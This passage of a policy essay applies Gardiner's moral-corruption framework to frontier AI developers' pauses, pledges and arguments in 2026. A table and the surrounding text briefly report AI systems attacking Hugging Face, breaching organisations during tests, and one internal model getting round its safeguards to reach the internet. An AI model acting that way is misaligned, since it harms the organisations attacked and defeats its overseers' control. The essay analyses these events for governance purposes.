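Gardiner would probably expect little from either body. When the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists and other public figures, suggested reforms to the climate talks, he dismissed transparency and a new scientific advisory board as "weak measures". On his analysis, if people alive now benefit from emissions and later generations suffer the harm, a more accurate estimate of that harm gives the living no new selfish reason to stop. Glavovic and his co-authors go further and argue that more research and traditional advocacy have not changed what governments do about climate. They propose a moratorium on climate science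 in protest. This seems an odd remedy, but emissions have risen through three decades of IPCC reports, which supports their complaint.

The objection is weaker for AI. The people who read the panel's reports might themselves be among the victims, so better evidence could change what even a selfish government wants. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments also cooperated well when they knew where the danger began, so a panel that could locate a threshold for AI would be especially valuable.

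A scientific panel on AI may not be able to assess AI risks independently, because developers own most of the evidence about their systems. Climate scientists, by contrast, can use thermometer readings and ice cores that no oil company controls. Chatham House reports that regulators depend largely on what companies choose to tell them, and a panel in the same position could only summarise what developers had decided to publish. Access to unreleased models would therefore matter more than the number or distinction of the panel's members.

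Politics could also weaken the findings of an intergovernmental panel on AI. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and copying this procedure would give the United States and China a chance to soften any finding they disliked. *Best practices already exist*, an essay on European and multilateral policymaking, argues that AI governance lacks political will more than it lacks research. It describes about ten civil-society organisations that privately believed AI could threaten humanity's survival but signed a joint document that named no risks.

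The ozone treaty offers a better design. Its members must review their limits at least every four years, based on expert assessments. They can then tighten the limits on substances the treaty already covers, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. The change binds every member without a new round of ratification. The science mattered because governments had already agreed how to act on it. The UN's AI panel, by contrast, reports to a dialogue that can't set limits.

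## The conduct of AI developers and the charge of moral corruption

No treaty limits dangerous AI, so restraint in 2026 came mostly from the companies that build it. Because there are few of them, they should be able to cooperate more easily than nearly 200 countries can. But companies' competitive positions change quickly in AI, so it also matters how long the group stays small.

### How concentrated AI development is

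Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord build leading models: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are close behind, so a generous list of frontier developers would have about ten names.

Computing power is concentrated too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity in its dataset and China had 15 per cent. Companies owned 80 per cent of the total, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers, and developers keep many of their figures secret, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much computing power each developer has.

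The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

The gap in time is much smaller than the gap in hardware. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models overall. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay of 30 November 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Many Chinese developers let people download their models, so his estimate of the Chinese lag is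 also a rough guide to the open-weight lag.

These figures suggest that the group at the front could stay small for years, because each new generation of models costs more to build, but that any particular ability spreads quickly. If a leading company built a dangerous system, others could probably match it within three to twelve months, and once someone published the weights, nobody could recall them. An agreement among today's leaders would therefore need to cover their followers within about a year. Control over chips might last longer, since a rival to TSMC or ASML would take many years to build.

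By the same figures, a developer that held back for six weeks would lose nearly half of a three-month lead, about a quarter of a six-month lead and an eighth of a twelve-month lead, if rivals carried on at their usual pace.

### What developers promised and did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it should have before it builds more capable models. The company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

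A company that pauses only when it is well ahead will keep going when the race is close. In the 2013 race model, teams that can see one another's capabilities take the fewest precautions in such close races.

By September Amodei was asking for more restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". The Ukrainian outlet UA.News reported, in the Chinese version of its article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, that President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, were sceptical. Nvidia makes money when others build AI infrastructure, so it would lose orders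 if they built fewer models.

Employees of AI companies also applied pressure. Some signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of rushing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

The two companies also stopped some of their work:

| Month | Company | What came before | What it stopped | For how long |
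|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, but its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Its models breached three organisations during tests | External cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | An internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No fixed end; by 30 November OpenAI spoke of it as past |
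| November | Anthropic | No incident, according to the company | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

The August entries are the companies' own accounts, taken from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause and reports OpenAI's claim that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

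OpenAI's second pause began only weeks after the first ended. That counts in its favour, because it shows the company was willing to stop again. It also suggests that OpenAI's fixes in August were not enough.

### The announcements of 30 November

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large amount of data. Amodei said that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached.

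The pause is narrower than the headlines suggest. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and will extend the pause if it isn't satisfied by January.

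Anthropic announced a second limit on itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable, though safety research can go ahead. Amodei compared the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor, because he hopes it will slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

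A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limit would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humans lose control over the future, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

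A ceiling needs a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and promised to publish its results. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes it hard to compare different companies' models. This is a serious weakness. Barrett and Dannenberg's students stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the danger began, and developers would have a similar problem if they couldn't agree on how far their models had advanced.

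### Acting alone and waiting for others

Some of this restraint was unilateral. Anthropic delayed its model and OpenAI stopped training without needing anyone else to act first. The rest depends on what others do. Anthropic's February policy depends on how far behind its rivals are. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose to reckless ones, and Amodei wants limits in federal law because he thinks voluntary measures can't ensure general compliance.

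If PD2 were strictly true of these companies, none would have paused alone. They did pause, but only for weeks, and three of the four pauses came after their own systems had misbehaved. After an accident like that, a company has selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. Better security also protects its most valuable property from theft. The November delay is the best evidence of a motive beyond self-interest, since the company says no incident prompted it and had already given up its pledge to pause in a close race. Even so, six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with the years of delay recommended in some of the earlier models.

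The two companies' proposals for everyone else are more ambitious. Amodei proposes that a regulator should be able to ban the release of a dangerous model, and that companies should assess risks before training a model or using it internally. He suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may be used to improve its successors. Anthropic's self-imposed waiting period is 14 days. A law could slow frontier AI development as a whole by limiting the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable. Amodei would prefer a law that forbids them from training or deploying models above a given level of ability without matching safeguards.

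The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is roughly what we would expect in a stag hunt, where each party will give up much more if the others are bound to do the same. We would also expect it from a company that risks little by proposing laws that may never pass. We could test these explanations by seeing whether Anthropic still supports the longer period when a bill containing it is close to passing.

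The small number of AI developers also creates a legal problem that countries don't face. If competitors agreed to slow down together, a court might treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. A slowdown imposed by law would avoid this problem, so the companies need government action even if they trust one another completely.

### Eight forms of moral corruption

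None of this shows whether the reasons developers give are good. Gardiner lists eight ways people can distort a moral problem to suit themselves: distraction, complacency, unreasonable doubt, selective attention, delusion, pandering, false witness and hypocrisy. He leaves most of them undefined and expects anyone who follows climate politics to recognise them.

Gardiner explains one form of moral corruption, selective attention. A perfect moral storm contains several problems, so people can dwell on those that seem to excuse inaction and neglect those that demand action. For instance, a politician may talk at length about scientific uncertainty and the cost of cutting emissions while saying little about the scientific consensus or what each generation passes on to the next.

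Gardiner suspects that theorists do this too. Economists and political scientists usually describe climate change as a global storm, which draws attention to international politics and uncertain science and makes action look difficult. This description leaves out the conflict between generations and draws attention away from the duties to future people that make action look urgent. He suggests that the global model may be popular partly because it is convenient for people alive now.

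He offers this as an unpleasant possibility and doesn't try to prove it. An innocent explanation is that economists had well-developed models of conflicts between countries long before they had models of conflicts between generations that never meet. The suspicion would be stronger if the same theorists resisted the intergenerational model after someone pointed it out to them.

The AI debate has its own version of the global storm, in which a company or country can't slow down because its rivals won't. A focus on rivalry hides less here than it does with climate, because the harm may fall on people alive now. But it can hide how much the speaker wants to win. It also leaves out the people who have not agreed to the risk, and the successors who would inherit a gradual loss of control. (This application to AI is not Gardiner's.)

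#### The Dashwoods

Gardiner illustrates moral corruption with Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood promises his dying father that he will help his stepmother and half-sisters. He first plans to give the sisters £3,000 between them. His wife, Fanny, objects that they are only half-sisters and that he has a son of his own. She persuades him, one reasonable-sounding step at a time, that his father meant only that he should help them move house and occasionally send them fish and game.

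In Gardiner's view, the governments that signed the 1992 climate convention made a promise much like John's, to protect present and future generations, and had strong reasons to act even without it. He worries more about John than about Fanny, because John has to decide. Likewise, his main target is the public discussion of climate change. Sincere people can do as much damage as cynical ones if their argument is convenient enough, so he cares less about people's motives than about whether governments and citizens accept bad arguments.

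Anthropic's February rewrite is a little like Fanny persuading John to reduce his offers, because it weakened a promise for a reason that many people would find sensible. But John only ever lowered his offers, whereas Anthropic also moved in the other direction when it delayed its next model in November.

#### How the charge could fail

An accusation of self-deception is easy to make and hard to answer, because a denial can look like more self-deception. The following criteria, which are not Gardiner's, concern what people do and argue, since outsiders can check these. Each includes what would clear the accused.

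| Form | The charge is supported if a developer ... | It fails if the developer ... |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | carries on as before after its own systems fail badly | stops the work and changes it |
| Unreasonable doubt | demands far stronger evidence for dangers than for benefits | applies the same standard to both |
| Selective attention | blames rivals for its speed but opposes rules that would bind them | backs such rules when they might pass |
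| Hypocrisy | asks others to keep limits that it breaks itself | keeps the limits first, at some cost |
| Distraction | raises one danger mainly to avoid rules about another | accepts effective rules about both |

Delusion, pandering and false witness are harder for outsiders to test for, because they depend on what a company's leaders know or believe. Evaluators with access to internal records could at least check for false witness by comparing those records with public claims.

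The charge of complacency is fairly weak against OpenAI and Anthropic, since both stopped work after failures. The charge of hypocrisy is less clear-cut. Anthropic accepted a delay before any law required one, which counts in its favour, but it also decides for itself when it has met its new standard. If it resumed training in January while its outside evaluators still thought its safeguards were inadequate, the charge of hypocrisy would be hard to rebut.

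The evidence on selective attention is mixed. Amodei's proposals would bind every company at or near the frontier, although he leaves it to regulators to say where the frontier begins. In October, however, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. Semafor reported that one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it, particularly on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei now says federal law should be a minimum and states should be free to go further. OpenAI wants common standards but, as UA.News points out, has not explained the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke them.

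### Building it before someone worse does

The most important argument to test in this way is that careful developers must build dangerous AI before careless ones do. Gardiner has examined a very similar argument about geoengineering, which means deliberately manipulating the environment on a global scale.

In 2006 the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen revived interest in spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the earth. He accepted that cutting emissions would be far better, but thought it a "pious wish" to expect it. Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, sets out the case for research in nine steps and calls it the Arm the Future argument. The table condenses it and puts the argument about AI beside it. (The AI column is not his.)

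| Step | Geoengineering | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cutting emissions would be by far the best policy | It would be best if nobody built dangerous AI before they could control it |
| 2 | Countries have made little progress and probably won't soon | Developers and states have agreed on no limits and probably won't soon |
| 3 | People may later face a choice between catastrophe and geoengineering | People may soon face a choice between careless and careful developers |
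| 4 | Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad | Both are bad, but careful developers are less bad |
| 5 | Geoengineering will be an option only if research starts now | Careful developers will be in front only if they build now |
| 6 | So research should start now | So careful developers should build now |

Gardiner warns that people often claim an emergency to exempt themselves from ordinary morality. He gives the example of a family that expects climate change to cause global chaos. The family reasons that fighting for survival is bad but starving is worse, and that they can't fight well without training, so they take the children out of school and teach them combat in a fortified camp. Each step seems plausible, but the family has evaded its responsibility to help prevent the chaos.

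#### The prophecy that fulfils itself

The Arm the Future argument assumes that research won't make the emergency more likely. Gardiner doubts this, because politicians who expect a technical rescue may feel less pressure to cut emissions. Large projects also create institutions with an interest in finishing them.

The objection is stronger for AI, because a careful AI company joins the race it fears, whereas a scientist who studies sulphate particles adds almost nothing to global warming. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google's lead, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic because they were worried about OpenAI. Each group believed it would be the careful one, and each added another competitor to the race.

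An example with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose a careless developer would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a careful rival with a 10 per cent chance enters and wins half the time, the overall risk falls to 20 per cent. But if the extra competition makes both companies cut corners, and their risks rise to 40 and 20 per cent, the overall risk returns to 30 per cent. The careful company's entry has then made no one safer, although its shareholders may have made a lot of money.

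#### Other options and extra debts

People who are only preparing for an emergency still have time to prevent it. As Gardiner puts it, anyone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull the child out, but someone who foresees such an accident could build a wall. Instead of researching geoengineering, the present generation could fund a huge project to make clean energy cheap, or it could stockpile solar panels for an emergency. Similarly, a company worried about careless rivals could work on ways to verify that nobody is training a forbidden model, or study the safety of existing models without building stronger ones.

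In later work, Gardiner describes what he calls creative myopia. Someone gives strong moral reasons for a course of action, but those reasons support it only because the person has already ruled out better options for less worthy motives. If a developer says it must build AI to protect humanity, we can ask whether the same aim would favour some less profitable course, and why the developer rejected it. The developer may have an honest answer, for example that research on older models might reveal little about newer ones.

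Gardiner also argues that people who cause an emergency owe more than those who only foresee one. If our failure to cut emissions forces our successors to use a dangerous technology, we owe them more than research on it. We might owe them a large compensation fund, or have to run greater risks ourselves. A company that has intensified the AI race could likewise owe the public more than good behaviour. Amodei accepts part of this, since he says companies that follow the rules should still be liable for damage.

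#### Why the careful company would stay careful

Gardiner calls a further difficulty the paradox of political inertia. Advocates of geoengineering say that politics is too weak to produce emissions cuts, yet they assume it could produce geoengineering with fair global governance and compensation for victims. If inertia prevents one demanding policy, it will probably prevent the other, and governments may adopt a much nastier version of geoengineering than its advocates had in mind.

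The corresponding argument for AI has the same problem. It assumes that competition is too strong for developers to hold back, but also that a careful developer in the lead will hold back when it matters. Anthropic's record in 2026 gives some support to both assumptions. It dropped a pledge in February because of competition, but in November it gave up at least six weeks despite it. Nobody knows what it would do if safety required a year, since by Amodei's own figures Chinese developers could have caught up by then.

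Money will make this harder. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. Investors seemed relaxed about the delay announced eleven days later, as the shares rose 16 per cent that day to $106.45, but other good news came out the same day, including the company's addition to a major share index. A pause long enough to threaten revenue would be a much better test of how investors react.

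### The developers' defence

Anthropic has long described its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Such developers can study the most capable systems directly and show which safeguards are practical. Being at the frontier also gives them influence. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Altman answered almost immediately, and it is hard to imagine him doing so for a company with no frontier model.

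Defenders can also say that Gardiner was considering a more distant emergency. Most people who made the Arm the Future argument expected the emergency in the second half of this century at the earliest, which left time to try everything else first. If dangerous AI is only a few years away and several companies are already building it, the choice between careful and careless developers is much closer to being the only one available.

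In reply to Gardiner, Freiman (2022) argues in *Picking Our Poison* that if we really have to choose between geoengineering and a climate catastrophe, we should choose geoengineering as the lesser evil. Their positions are closer than they look, because Gardiner agrees that geoengineering could be justified in some circumstances and that those circumstances might arise. He objects that its advocates are too quick to declare that we must choose between the two.

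The developers' case therefore depends on whether their choice is forced. For a single company, it may be. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would carry on, and one of the more vocal supporters of regulation would be gone. But the American and Chinese governments could stop most of these companies at once. On Gardiner's view, the people to watch are those who hear the argument, and a government that accepts "someone else will build it" as a reason to do nothing has much less excuse than the company that said it.

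The defence also depends on the careful developers being right that they are more careful than their competitors. Nearly every company in the race can say that somebody else is less careful. Outside evaluators could provide some independent evidence of whether a developer's claim is true, which is a good reason to treat that promise as more important than the essays.

### Companies that announce the danger

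The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic tell the public that their own technology could escape human control. Fossil-fuel companies behaved differently. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes showed in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) that Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming with considerable accuracy from the late 1970s. The company nonetheless publicly cast doubt on climate science for years, a clear case of unreasonable doubt.

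The charge of unreasonable doubt therefore fits these two companies poorly. Because they have openly warned of a catastrophe, they also couldn't claim after one that nobody could have known.

AI developers can still benefit from warning about AI's risks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to win rules that would keep out competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and are mostly wary of the industry. He thinks business loses power as an issue becomes more politically important.

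The journalist Reed Albergotti sees a simpler motive. Each generation of models costs far more than the last, so a slower race would save the laboratories billions and make it easier for investors to see how they will become profitable. This motive doesn't make the warnings false. If restraint is also profitable, that is good for safety, but the restraint is weaker evidence of the companies' morals, and some of it may last only while it remains profitable.

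### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The opposite complaint is that discussion of superintelligence draws attention away from what AI is already doing. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), an essay by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, describes a hypothetical billionaire who has invested in a technology that does harm now and might wipe out humanity later. Regulating the present harms would hurt profits, so the billionaire promotes thinkers who worry about the distant danger, hoping the public will conclude that someone is dealing with the big problem and put up with the smaller ones. Kaspersen and Wallach observe that institutes that study existential risk from AI get much of their money from the same billionaires who fund advanced AI, but they don't accuse the researchers themselves of bad faith.

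*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the German organisation AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that companies can worry about extinction in public at no financial risk. Their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. Rules against discrimination or election misinformation, however, would cost them money today.

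Loi and colleagues also object to the arithmetic behind many of the warnings. If we multiply even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future lives, the result outweighs any violation of the rights of people alive today. The probabilities are personal judgements about an unprecedented event, unlike the odds of a coin toss. The calculation may also overlook slower routes to disaster, such as human rights abuses that weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against any large threat.

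That last route closely resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, and it gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about present harms too. The objection to the arithmetic is weaker against people who, like Häggström, fear a disaster soon, because they don't need to count future lives.

The argument about incentives has held up less well since 2025. Amodei's proposals would let a regulator block a product, and both companies have held back work because of dangers that critics call speculative. OpenAI says it lost ground because of its pause. Laws aimed at catastrophe, such as California's, also require companies to report serious incidents, which is a form of accountability in the present.

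Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the experiments measured public concern, and Kaspersen and Wallach are at least as concerned about research money and politicians' time, which can't be spent on one problem without leaving less for the other.

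The charge can also be made against people who stress present harms. Gardiner warns that emphasizing the needs of people alive today, especially the poor, can be a tempting excuse for neglecting later generations. People who dismiss the danger of losing control of AI because discrimination is happening now could be making the same mistake. Emphasis on either danger is suspicious when someone uses it to oppose rules about the other.

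By that standard, the draft bill leaked in October deserves more attention than most of the essays. Many American rules on present harms from AI are state laws. If a company won federal rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for cancelling those laws, that would prove the critics' charge of distraction. The charge fails in the most important case so far if the company instead supports federal rules that leave the state laws in force, as Amodei now says he does.
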